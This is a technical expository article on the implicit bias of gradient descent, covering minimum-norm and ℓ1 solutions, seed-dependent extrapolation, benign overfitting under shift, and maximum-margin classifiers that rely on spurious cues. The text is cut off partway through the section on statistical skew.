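# Which interpolating solutions gradient methods select, and how they extrapolate to unseen inputs

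## Many functions fit the same data

A machine-learning model with enough adjustable numbers can usually reproduce its training data exactly in many different ways. These exact fits may disagree on every other input. A training procedure's tendency to arrive at some exact fits rather than others, without any explicit penalty, is called its implicit bias. This bias is relevant to why large neural networks do well on new data and to what they do with inputs unlike any in their training data.

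The line f(x) = x passes through the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). So does every curve f(x) = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2), whatever the number c, because the added term is zero at x = 0, 1 and 2. At x = 10, the line gives 10, the curve with c = 1 gives 730 and the curve with c = −1 gives −710. The wave f(x) = x + sin(πx) also fits the three points. It matches the line at every whole number but differs from it in between. At x = 2.5, for example, the wave gives 3.5 and the line gives 2.5. The three points alone don't justify choosing the line over the other functions, though most people would draw it.

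### How training picks one

The model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, which form a vector θ. The training loss L(θ) measures how badly the model fits its n training examples. For numerical labels, the usual choice is the mean squared error, L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)². Gradient descent starts from an initial θ, often random, and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η∇L(θₜ₋₁), where η sets the step size. Letting the steps shrink towards zero gives gradient flow, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Its path is smooth and often easier to analyse, so many theorems about implicit bias concern gradient flow.

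A model with more parameters than training examples is overparameterized. An interpolating solution is a setting of the parameters, or the function it gives, that fits every training example exactly. Overparameterized models typically have infinitely many. Large neural networks often generalize well despite this freedom, which researchers traditionally expected to do harm. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, illustrates the concern with noisy points from a degree-3 polynomial. A degree-8 polynomial fits the points more closely than a degree-3 one but predicts new points worse. Vardi notes that most solutions that fit a large network's training data generalize badly, but gradient-based training seems biased toward the ones that generalize well, even when the loss contains no penalty on complexity.

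A model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ trained on the single input (1, 2) with label 1 fits the data whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, so its interpolating solutions form a line. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses this equation to compare two selection rules. Gradient flow on the weights themselves, starting from zero, ends at the minimum-norm solution, (1/5, 2/5). If each weight is instead written as the square of a new parameter, gradient flow on the new parameters from a very small positive start brings the weights near (0, 1/2). For the new input (10, 0), the weights (1/5, 2/5) predict 2 and the weights (0, 1/2) predict 0, even though the data and the loss were the same.

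For a classifier, an exact fit means labeling every training example correctly. Classifiers commonly minimize the logistic loss, which never reaches zero. It approaches zero as the parameters grow without limit, so we ask which direction they grow in.

### Inside and outside the data

"Interpolation" has two meanings. In everyday numerical work, it means predicting values between known points. An interpolating solution is one that passes through the known points, but its predictions between them may be very poor. With c = 1000, the cubic above still fits all three points, yet at x = 1.5 it lies 375 below the line.

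Extrapolation is a model's behaviour on inputs outside the region or distribution that its training data came from. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines a precise measure of it. Let D be the support of the training distribution, roughly the set of inputs that training could have contained, and let g be the true function. The extrapolation error of a model f is its expected loss, E[ℓ(f(x), g(x))], over inputs x from a distribution P that lies wholly outside D. The error therefore depends on the choice of P. The definition also assumes that there is a correct answer g(x) outside D, which the three points at the start do not determine. A network flexible enough to approximate any function could in principle do anything outside D, but Xu and colleagues point out that training by gradient descent constrains what it does.

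Interpolation can also be defined geometrically, using the convex hull of the dataset. This is the smallest convex region that contains all the points. In the plane, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count a prediction as interpolation when the input falls inside or on the hull and as extrapolation otherwise. They argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, interpolation by this definition almost surely never happens. An appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already used the same definition and given the reason, which is that volume concentrates near the boundary in high dimensions. The outer 5% of the radius holds about 10% of a disc's area, but more than 99% of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball. Nearly all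 new points land in this thin outer shell, where a finite sample leaves most of the space uncovered.

Whether real test data lie outside the hull depends on the coordinates used to represent them. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification requires significant extrapolation even in a 64-dimensional feature space. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) used an autoencoder to compress the activity of trained networks further, and found that most test samples then fell inside the hull and that closeness to the training data tracked accuracy better than hull membership did. For models of atomic systems, *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials* (2021) found that predictions were almost exclusively outside the hull, and similarly proposed the local density of training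 points as the better guide to where a model is accurate.

The choice of definition matters because the hull definition counts as extrapolation both an ordinary test photograph from the same source as the training set and a photograph of a kind absent from that set. Networks often handle the ordinary photograph well, but this is no evidence about how they handle the unfamiliar one. The hull definition also misses inputs in a gap in the middle of the training range, which lie inside the hull but outside the support. The support and the distribution are therefore more useful boundaries for studying which solution training selected.

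### Kinds of extrapolation test

Experimenters test models outside the training distribution in several ways. They may make the inputs larger, as Xu and colleagues do when they test networks on graphs with sizes and edge weights not seen in training. They may withhold a region of the input space, such as every input where a yes-or-no variable has a particular value. They may also withhold combinations of features that appear separately in training, such as a camel on grass when the training images show camels only in deserts. For models that read text or symbols, a common test uses sequences longer than any in training.

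In the remaining kind of test, two cues both predict the label throughout training but predict different labels in the test. If every training image of a camel has sand behind it, then "camel" and "sand" fit the labels equally well, and an image of a camel on grass shows which cue the model uses. The correct answer therefore depends on which cue the experimenter intended. A model with a low score may have learned from its data but used the other cue.

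Testing a model on inputs where two rules disagree can show which rule it learned. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers to label strings of parentheses as true or false. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing as opening parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so both rules fit the training data perfectly. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind. The test then used 1,000 strings with equal counts but the wrong order, such as "))((", which the counting rule labels true and the nesting rule labels false.

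Sixty-six models labeled every test string true, as a pure counting rule would. Only three labeled every string false, though 28 labeled at least 90% of them false. Another 18 rejected about 55% of the strings. Li and colleagues compared these models' answers string by string and found that they labeled a string true when it began with an opening parenthesis, rather than mixing counting and nesting. This first-symbol rule gives wrong answers on half of the negative training strings, so the models must have relied on it only outside the training distribution.

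A test designed to separate two solutions can therefore miss a third. Similarly, in the opening example, a test at x = 3 separates the wave from the cubics but not from the line. Test results also don't show why a model learned a particular solution. All 18 first-symbol models had one layer and were trained without weight decay, a standard explicit penalty on large parameters. With weight decay, every one-layer model learned to count. No one-layer model learned nesting, while two-layer models tended towards it. In the most extreme cases, changing only the starting parameters or only the order of the data moved the test score by more than 90 percentage points.

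Small differences between runs call for more caution, because a finite test set adds noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT, a 2018 language model, on a paraphrase recognition task. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of the error between runs was 0.80 points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 points over the whole distribution from which the test examples were drawn. Most of the apparent difference came from which examples happened to be in the test set. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in their error over the whole distribution.

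### Retrained models that agree in distribution and disagree outside it

If more than one solution fits the training data, repeating the training with a different random seed may produce a different one. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All runs began from the same pretrained model and, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), differed only in the random initialization of the final classifier and the random batching of the examples. On held-out data similar to the training data, accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%.

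The runs were then tested on HANS, a test set where shared words are a misleading cue. In the training data, when two sentences share many words, one tends to follow from the other. But "the doctor visited the lawyer" shares all its words with "the lawyer visited the doctor", and neither implies the other. When subject and object were swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% across runs. McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many local minima, and that a learner with weak inductive biases favors none of them over the others.

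In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models with equally good held-out performance. This definition doesn't require an exact fit to the training data, so it also covers models that don't interpolate.

The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average infectious period D. Early in an outbreak, almost everyone is still susceptible, and the number of infections I follows dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)·I. The early data therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. For example, β = 0.2 per day with D = 10 days and β = 1.1 per day with D = 1 day both give an early growth rate of 0.1 per day. However, the model predicts that at the peak about 15% of the population is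 infected at once with the ten-day disease, and about 0.4% with the one-day disease. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the starting value of D determined the forecast.

They also analysed networks that fit the training data exactly, with a random, fixed first layer and a minimum-norm second layer. Two such networks with independently drawn first layers had the same error on inputs from the training distribution. But a small shift of the inputs, designed to hurt one network, roughly tripled that network's error and barely affected the other's.

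The size of the effect varied in practical networks. Fifty copies of the image classifier ResNet-50, which differed only in their random seed, averaged 75.9% on the standard ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. When the brightness was changed instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. The group also repeated the HANS experiment with five pretraining runs of BERT and 20 fine-tuning runs from each. HANS scores again varied widely, and they depended on both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. The rank correlation between ordinary accuracy and HANS accuracy was 0.07, so choosing the run with the best ordinary accuracy would hardly have helped to find one that did well on HANS.

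A spread between seeds also helps diagnose why a model fails. D'Amour and colleagues contrast failures that vary between seeds with failures that come from the data, such as a skin-cancer classifier that relies on the ink doctors used to mark suspicious lesions. When the ink carries information that the rest of the image lacks, the most accurate model on the training distribution has to use it, so retraining should reproduce the defect. But when all runs fail the same way, the cause may be either the data or an implicit bias that pulls them all to the same unwanted solution.

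Experiments from 2026 show the same pattern in newer settings. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small Transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning question used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world. They tested the models on questions that mixed the two groups. Final pretraining losses lay within a 5% band, and the median model scored 0.89 on new questions that did not mix the groups. Accuracy on mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 models reached 0.30, and only two of those were among the 27 with the lowest pretraining loss.

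Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with six seeds on 460 hours of clean recordings. Word error rates differed by 0.04 points on held-out speech from the same collection and by 8.57 points on another collection, Common Voice. The seed with the lowest error rate on the held-out speech had the highest on Common Voice. Every run started from the same parameters, so the seed affected only the order of the data and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Training on the 460 hours three times instead of once did not reduce the seed's effect on error gaps between demographic groups. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced that effect on most measures but did not eliminate it.

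## Linear regression and the minimum-norm solution

In linear regression, we can calculate exactly which fit gradient descent selects and how much of the starting parameters remains after training. The model predicts w·x for an input x with d coordinates. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the n training inputs, and let y be the vector of their labels. The mean squared error is L(w) = (1/n)‖Xw − y‖², and its gradient is (2/n)Xᵀ(Xw − y). Multiplying a vector by Xᵀ sums the training inputs, weighted by the vector's entries. Each gradient step therefore changes w by a weighted sum of the training inputs, where each input's weight is proportional to the model's current error on it.

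### The exact fit nearest the start

After any number of steps from a start w₀, the weights have the form w = w₀ + Xᵀa for some vector a. In other words, they never leave the start plus the span of the training inputs, which is the set of all their combinations. If training reaches an exact fit, then X(w₀ + Xᵀa) = y. When no training input is a combination of the others, this equation has one solution, a = (XXᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xw₀), and the final weights are

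w∞ = w₀ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xw₀) = w₀ + X⁺(y − Xw₀).

The matrix X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X. The form with X⁺ also holds when some inputs are linear combinations of others, provided an exact fit exists.

The solution w∞ is the exact fit closest to w₀. Any other exact fit equals w∞ + z for some nonzero z with Xz = 0. Since z is perpendicular to every training input, it is also perpendicular to w∞ − w₀, which is a linear combination of those inputs. By the Pythagorean theorem, ‖w∞ + z − w₀‖² = ‖w∞ − w₀‖² + ‖z‖², so the other fit is farther from w₀. When w₀ = 0, gradient descent therefore converges to the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm (the ordinary length of the weight vector).

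The step size doesn't appear in the formula and only has to be small enough for training to converge. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, note that training converges if the step sizes never exceed the reciprocal of the loss's largest curvature and don't shrink to zero. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, stays in the same span and has the same limit if it converges to an exact fit. Giving some examples more weight in the loss doesn't change the limit either.

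Suppose the single training input (1, 2) from the earlier example now has label 5. The weights fit it exactly when w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Gradient descent starting from zero moves along (1, 2) at every step, so the weights always have the form (c, 2c). They fit when c + 4c = 5, so gradient descent ends at (1, 2). With a step size of 0.05, the error halves at each step, and with 0.1 it reaches zero after one step. The final weights predict 0 at the new input (2, −1) and 1 at (1, 0). An optimizer that used only the signs of the gradient's components would leave the line of weights (c, 2c) and select a different fit.

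### Directions absent from the data

We can split any new input x into a part x∥ in the span of the training inputs and a part x⊥ perpendicular to all of them. The trained model predicts

f(x) = w∞·x∥ + w₀·x⊥.

The data determine the first term, so it is the same for every exact fit. In the example, all exact fits predict 50 at (10, 20), however far that is from the training point. The second term comes entirely from the initial weights. The input (2, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 2), so training does not change the prediction there. If the weights start at (2, −1) instead of zero, they end at (3, 1), which also fits the label 5 but predicts 5 at the input (2, −1) and 3 at (1, 0).

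Starting from zero weights thus amounts to guessing that unseen directions have no effect on the label. Starting from random weights gives a different guess with each seed. If the initial weights are independent with mean zero and standard deviation s, predictions at x vary between seeds with standard deviation s‖x⊥‖. This is a simple case of the seed effects described earlier.

To find the error on test inputs from another distribution, suppose that the labels are y = Xw* + ε, with true weights w* and independent noise of variance σ². Let P = X⁺X be the projection onto the span of the training inputs. The error in the weights is then

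w∞ − w* = (I − P)(w₀ − w*) + X⁺ε.

The first part is the initial error in directions that training never changed, and the second comes from fitting the noise. Let Σ_T = E[xxᵀ] describe how far the test inputs extend in each direction. The expected squared error, beyond the noise in the test labels themselves, is

‖(I − P)(w₀ − w*)‖²_{Σ_T} + σ² tr((X⁺)ᵀΣ_T X⁺),

where ‖u‖²_Σ means uᵀΣu. An error in the weights costs nothing if the test inputs don't extend in its direction. In the example, suppose that the true weights are (3, 1) and training starts at zero. The squared error is 0 on all multiples of (1, 2), but 25t² on an input t·(2, −1).

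### When a harmless fit becomes harmful

A model that fits noisy labels exactly also fits the noise, but it may still predict well, which researchers call benign overfitting. This can happen when the inputs vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in a great many others. The model learns the signal along the strong directions and fits the noise along the weak ones. The fitted noise is spread over so many weak directions that it has little effect on the prediction for a typical new input.

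This protection depends on the test inputs also being small in the minor directions. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, bounded the error of minimum-norm regression under covariate shift, where the input distribution changes but the rule connecting inputs to labels does not. Their bounds use terms like those above, measured with the test covariance. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, allow any test covariance. According to them, the earlier analysis covers cases where the input coordinates are independent and the training and test covariances have the same principal directions.

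Suppose that there are k major directions, and that λⱼ is the variance of the training inputs in direction j. Up to a constant factor, the bound of Tang and colleagues on the error from fitting noise is

σ² · [(k/n)·A + (n/R)·B], with R = (Σλⱼ)²/Σλⱼ² over the minor directions.

R is the effective number of minor directions, and equals their actual number if their variances are equal. A is the ratio of test variance to training variance, averaged over the major directions. B is the corresponding average over the minor directions, weighted by λⱼ². Without a shift, A = B = 1, and the error is small if k is much smaller than n and R is much larger than n.

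The group's simulations used 10 major directions with variance 1 and n² minor directions with variance n^(−1.5). With n = 100, there are 10,000 minor directions with variance 0.001, so the two terms are k/n = 0.1 and n/R = 0.01. With the same weights, the second term rises to 1 if the test variance in the minor directions is 100 times larger, and to 10 if the test inputs have variance 1 in every direction. In the last case, the error from fitted noise is roughly ten times the noise variance.

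More data still help when the shift is bounded. Tang and colleagues multiplied the variance in the major or the minor directions by up to 100. Larger shifts increased the error of the minimum-norm fit, but the error still fell roughly as 1/n. Their bound requires the training inputs to have many minor directions. In those directions, it depends on the overall size of the test inputs but not on how that size is distributed among them.

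The error also depends on the true weights. A minimum-norm fit loses almost all of their component in the minor directions, because the examples span only a small part of that space. This loss is harmless as long as test inputs have only small components in those directions. Having more minor directions makes this part of the error less sensitive to a shift in the test inputs, but it doesn't recover the lost component.

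Tang and colleagues also proved a lower bound for ridge regression, which adds an explicit penalty on the squared length of the weights. In the case they constructed, the training inputs have variance 1 in k directions and about 1/√n in roughly √n others, while the test inputs have variance 1 in all of them. No choice of penalty makes the error fall faster than 1/√n. Principal component regression, which finds the k strongest directions and fits only along those, achieves a rate of 1/n if the true signal lies in those directions. In simulations, the errors fell as n^(−0.48) for the best ridge penalty and n^(−0.99) for principal component regression. The inputs in this case vary in fewer directions than there are examples, so the result concerns large shifts in general and not exact fitting.

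Tang and colleagues note that gradient descent reaches the same exact linear fit even when the training examples are reweighted to resemble the test distribution, so reweighting cannot improve the fit.

Benign overfitting can be fragile even when training and test inputs have the same distribution. *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (2026) gives a case where changing their covariance by less than 1/n in every direction turns benign overfitting into tempered overfitting, in which the error from fitted noise stays bounded but no longer vanishes as n grows. Such a small change can matter because it may affect many directions at once. In the example with n = 100, removing all but 200 of the minor directions changes no variance by more than 0.001, but raises n/R from 0.01 to 0.5.

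### How the parameterization changes the norm

The derivation so far assumed that gradient descent updates the weights directly. In a diagonal linear network, the weight on each input coordinate is the product of that coordinate's own parameters. The network still computes a linear function, but gradient descent may select a different one, as it did with the squared parameters in the earlier example.

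Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a version with weights wᵢ = pᵢ² − qᵢ², where every pᵢ and qᵢ starts at the same value α. The function therefore starts at zero for any initialization scale α. Let gᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to wᵢ. Under gradient flow, dpᵢ/dt = −2pᵢgᵢ and dqᵢ/dt = 2qᵢgᵢ, so each parameter grows or shrinks in proportion to its current size. Solving these equations gives

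wᵢ = 2α² sinh(4hᵢ), where hᵢ = −∫gᵢ dt.

The vector h is a combination of the training inputs, as w was in ordinary regression. When α is large, the hᵢ stay small and sinh is nearly linear, so w is also nearly a combination of the training inputs, and training approaches the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm. When α is tiny, the hᵢ must become large, where sinh grows exponentially. A coordinate with a slightly larger hᵢ then gets a much larger weight, and training approaches the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values.

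For the input (1, 2) with label 5, h is a multiple of (1, 2), which determines the weights for each α:

| Initialization scale α | Final weights | Prediction at (2, −1) | Prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | (1, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | −0.19 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | (0.155, 2.42) | −2.11 | 0.155 |
| 0.01 | (0.016, 2.49) | −2.46 | 0.016 |
| Towards zero | (0, 2.5) | −2.5 | 0 |

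The ℓ1 solution (0, 2.5) uses only the second coordinate, which needs less weight to produce the label. All five rows start from the zero function and fit the training example, so the data and the initial predictions are not enough to determine which extrapolation to expect.

Woodworth and colleagues found the exact penalty for every α. If gradient flow reaches an exact fit, it is the one that minimizes

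Q(w) = α² Σᵢ q(wᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, and for large z it grows like |z| log|z|. Which form applies therefore depends on the size of the final weights relative to α². The nearest-fit rule from ordinary regression doesn't carry over to the parameters p and q, because this penalty isn't the distance they travel from their starting values.

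A moderately large α is enough for the ℓ2 solution, but the ℓ1 solution may require an exponentially small α. In the table, the first weight is already below 1% of the second at α = 0.01. If the training input were (1, 1.01) instead, the same ratio would require an α of about 10⁻¹⁰¹. Starting so close to zero also slows training, because the gradient vanishes when all parameters are zero. Experiments with a "small" initialization may therefore still be far from the ℓ1 limit.

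A small initialization helps most when few inputs matter. If only r of d true weights are nonzero and the inputs are random, the ℓ1 solution predicts well with on the order of r·log d examples, while the ℓ2 solution needs on the order of d. Woodworth and colleagues found that the initialization scale α had to be extremely small when the number of examples was near the minimum, but could be much larger with a few more examples.

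The relative sizes of the initial parameters also matter, except in the limit as α approaches zero. With a very large α, doubling the initial values of p₁ and q₁ changes the solution in the example from (1, 2) to (2.5, 1.25), which predicts 3.75 at (2, −1) instead of 0. With more layers, the solution approaches the ℓ1 solution faster as α shrinks, and with three or more, α needs to be only polynomially small.

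Vardi reports that in two-layer fully connected linear networks, where the layers mix the coordinates, an infinitesimally small initialization leads to the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm. So a small initialization doesn't favor the ℓ1 norm in every linear network.

### Finite steps in deep diagonal networks

Results for gradient flow need not hold for the finite steps used in actual training. Gradient descent and gradient flow reach the same limit in ordinary linear regression, but not in a diagonal network. Suppose a parameter p in the diagonal network has gradient 2p·g, and the step size η satisfies ηg = 0.1. One gradient step multiplies p² by (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, while gradient flow over the same time, with g held constant, multiplies it by e^(−0.4) ≈ 0.67. With ηg = −0.1, the factors are 1.44 and 1.49. The discrete step gives a smaller p² in both cases, and these differences accumulate.

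Bartolomaeus and Rauhut analysed this effect for diagonal networks of any depth whose layers all start with the same positive values. They proved that gradient descent with small enough steps converges to an exact fit, which minimizes the same kind of penalty as under gradient flow, but for a perturbed starting point. The error term that defines the perturbation is at most proportional to the largest step size. Earlier results for deep networks needed exponentially small steps or allowed exponentially large errors.

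Because of the sign of their error term, the perturbed start is never larger than the actual one in any coordinate. Finite steps therefore act partly like a smaller initialization, but they don't shrink every coordinate by the same factor, so they also change the relative sizes of the starting parameters. The perturbation depends on the whole course of training, which makes the selected fit hard to predict. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut extended the analysis to stochastic gradient descent, and their experiments suggest that training tolerates larger steps than the theorem allows.

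Noise can also change the norm. Vardi describes results in which adding fresh noise to the labels at every step leads a diagonal network towards sparse weights, with few nonzero entries, even when the initial weights are large.

### ReLU networks on high-dimensional data

A ReLU unit outputs max(0, w·x), so an example with w·x < 0 contributes nothing to the gradient of that unit's weights. Because of this, gradient flow on a single ReLU unit does not always select the minimum-norm exact fit. Vardi reports that no non-trivial function of the weights describes, for every dataset, which exact fit it selects. However, if gradient flow from zero reaches an exact fit, the norm of the weights is at most twice the smallest norm of any exact fit.

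More precise results are possible when the inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, as random inputs in very high dimensions are. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, studied one or two ReLU units with fixed output signs. A single positive unit can't produce negative labels, so its best fit matches the positive labels and outputs zero for the rest. Gradient descent finds this fit, but its final weights are a distance of order √(n₋/V) from the minimum-norm weights, where n₋ is the number of negative labels and V is the total variance of the inputs.

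The difference arises at the start of training. The first step pushes w·x below zero for the examples with negative labels. These examples then stop contributing to the gradient, but the changes they made to the weights remain. If all labels are positive, this doesn't happen and the two solutions are the same. With one positive and one negative unit, the network can fit all the labels, and each unit fits the examples whose labels match its sign. At least one unit still keeps weight changes from examples of the opposite sign, so the result is never exactly the minimum-norm solution.

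In high dimensions, the two solutions are very close in absolute distance, as Lai and colleagues say, but the minimum-norm weights also shrink as V grows. For one unit, their length is roughly the square root of the sum of the squared positive labels divided by V. The relative difference therefore doesn't vanish if the data contain similar numbers of positive and negative labels of similar size, and it can affect extrapolation. For a training input x with a negative label, both solutions output zero at x. At −x, the minimum-norm solution outputs roughly zero, while the solution from gradient descent can give a clearly positive value.

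These theorems require an effective dimension that grows at least as fast as n², a small initialization at which every unit is active on every example, and a step size within a constant factor of 1/V. With a random initialization, w·x may start negative for an example with a positive label and stay negative, in which case a single unit never fits that example. Lai and colleagues extended the results to more units, but only for initializations that assign separate examples to separate groups of units.

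## Classification, maximum margins and misleading cues

Under the logistic loss, a linear classifier's weights keep growing during training, but its predicted labels depend only on the direction of the weights. Gradient descent selects a particular direction.

A linear classifier computes the score w·x and predicts label 1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. An input x with label −1 imposes the same condition on w as −x with label 1, so we can negate such inputs and treat every label as 1. The data are linearly separable if some vector u gives every training example a positive score.

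### Why the weights grow and their direction settles

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) found the direction in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. Their argument begins with the gradient of the logistic loss Σ log(1 + e^(−w·xᵢ)), which is −Σ sᵢxᵢ with sᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(w·xᵢ)). Every sᵢ and every u·xᵢ is positive, so moving the weights along u lowers the loss from any starting point. The gradient is therefore never zero, and no finite w minimizes the loss.

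With a small enough step size, gradient descent still drives the gradient towards zero. This requires every sᵢ to approach zero, so every score must grow without limit.

Once the scores are large, sᵢ is close to e^(−w·xᵢ). An example with a score of 10 then has about 22,000 times as much influence on the next step as one with a score of 20. Doubling the weights squares this ratio. Eventually almost all of the update comes from the examples with the lowest scores, called support vectors, and the weights point along a combination of them with non-negative coefficients. That is also the condition that identifies the solution of

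ŵ = argmin ‖w‖² subject to w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every i.

The distance from x to the decision boundary is w·x/‖w‖, so the shortest w that gives every example a score of at least 1 also has the largest margin, 1/‖ŵ‖. This sketch assumes that the direction settles. Soudry and colleagues proved that it does, and that after t steps

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The logarithm appears because the lowest score m grows at a rate proportional to e^(−m). The starting weights affect only ρ(t), so they don't change the limiting direction. On an input perpendicular to all the training data, however, they still determine the score, as in regression.

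The direction converges very slowly. Its error shrinks like 1/log t while the loss falls like 1/t, so halving the error left after a thousand steps takes until step one million. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) showed that for linear models with the exponential loss, step sizes that grow as the gradient vanishes improve the rate to log t/√t.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The loss can rise because, as the weights grow, the network assigns higher probability to its remaining wrong predictions. Most of the improvement came by epoch 400, when the training error was 0.07% and the validation error was 9.1%. Over the next 3,600 epochs,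 the validation error fell by only 0.2 points.

### Networks reach a stationary point of the margin problem

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by c multiplies its output by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. Their normalized margin is the lowest training score divided by ‖θ‖^L.

Lyu and Li (2019) showed in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* that once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases under gradient flow. They also showed that any direction the parameters approach is a KKT point of the margin-maximization problem, meaning it satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum. Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved in *Directional convergence and alignment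 in deep learning* that the parameters converge to a single direction. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the margin results beyond homogeneous networks, and *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) treats margins under other norms.

A KKT point has the best margin for a linear classifier, because the problem is convex, but it may not for a network. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, proved that fully connected linear networks of any depth reach the best margin. But training a two-layer ReLU network from a random start can converge to a direction that isn't even a local optimum.

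For example, suppose a network has two ReLU units with positive output weights, and its training inputs are (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label 1. One unit starts along (0, 1) and is active on both inputs. The other starts along (0, −1) and is active on neither, so it never changes. The first unit therefore has to fit both examples by itself, and it needs parameters with a squared norm of 8 to give each a score of 1. A squared norm of 3.9 would be enough if each unit fit one example. At the new input (1, 0), the one-unit solution gives a score of 0, while the two-unit solution gives 0.94.

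With some special data, the KKT point is the unique global optimum. *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (2022) describes such a case for networks with leaky ReLU units, which let negative inputs through at a reduced slope. Its decision boundary is then linear, so the network labels unseen inputs as a linear classifier would.

### A cue larger than the reliable feature

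Vardi notes that a large margin comes with standard guarantees of good generalization. Those guarantees concern new data from the training distribution. If the relation between a cue and the label changes, the maximum-margin classifier can be the wrong choice.

Suppose that each input has a reliable feature of size 1 and a cue of size 3. In training the two always agree, so every example is (1, 3) once the signs of the negative examples are flipped. The shortest weight vector that gives these examples a score of 1 is (0.1, 0.3), which puts three times as much weight on the cue as on the reliable feature. When the cue is reversed, the input is (1, −3) and its score is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so it is misclassified. The weights (1, 0) also fit the training data and would classify this input correctly, but they are about three times as long.

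Adding one reversed example to the training set changes the solution. The conditions w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1 together require w₁ ≥ 1, so the shortest solution is (1, 0), which gives the cue zero weight. This result does not depend on how many other examples there are.

Real training sets usually contain some reversed examples, yet networks trained on them often rely on the cue. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied why this happens in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, using tasks in which the reliable feature alone determines the label. They identified two causes, which they call statistical and geometric skews.

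### Unequal groups slow the convergence

The statistical skew comes from stopping training at a finite time. Let a fraction p of the examples be (1, 3) and the rest (1, −3). The first gradient step from zero weights points along the average example, (1, 3(2p − 1)). If p = 0.9, this is (1, 2.4), which gives the (1, −3) examples a negative score, so their loss rises at first. In this setup, that happens whenever p exceeds 5/9. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar condition for networks with separate parts for the reliable feature and the cues.

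Later steps only partly correct the error. Under gradient flow on the exponential loss e^(−w·x), the cue weight w₂ stops changing when the two groups' contributions to its gradient cancel, which happens when pe^(−3w₂) = (1 − p)e^(3w₂), or w₂ = (1/6) log(p/(1 − p)). The weight on the reliable feature keeps growing like log t, so the cue's share shrinks only like 1/log t.

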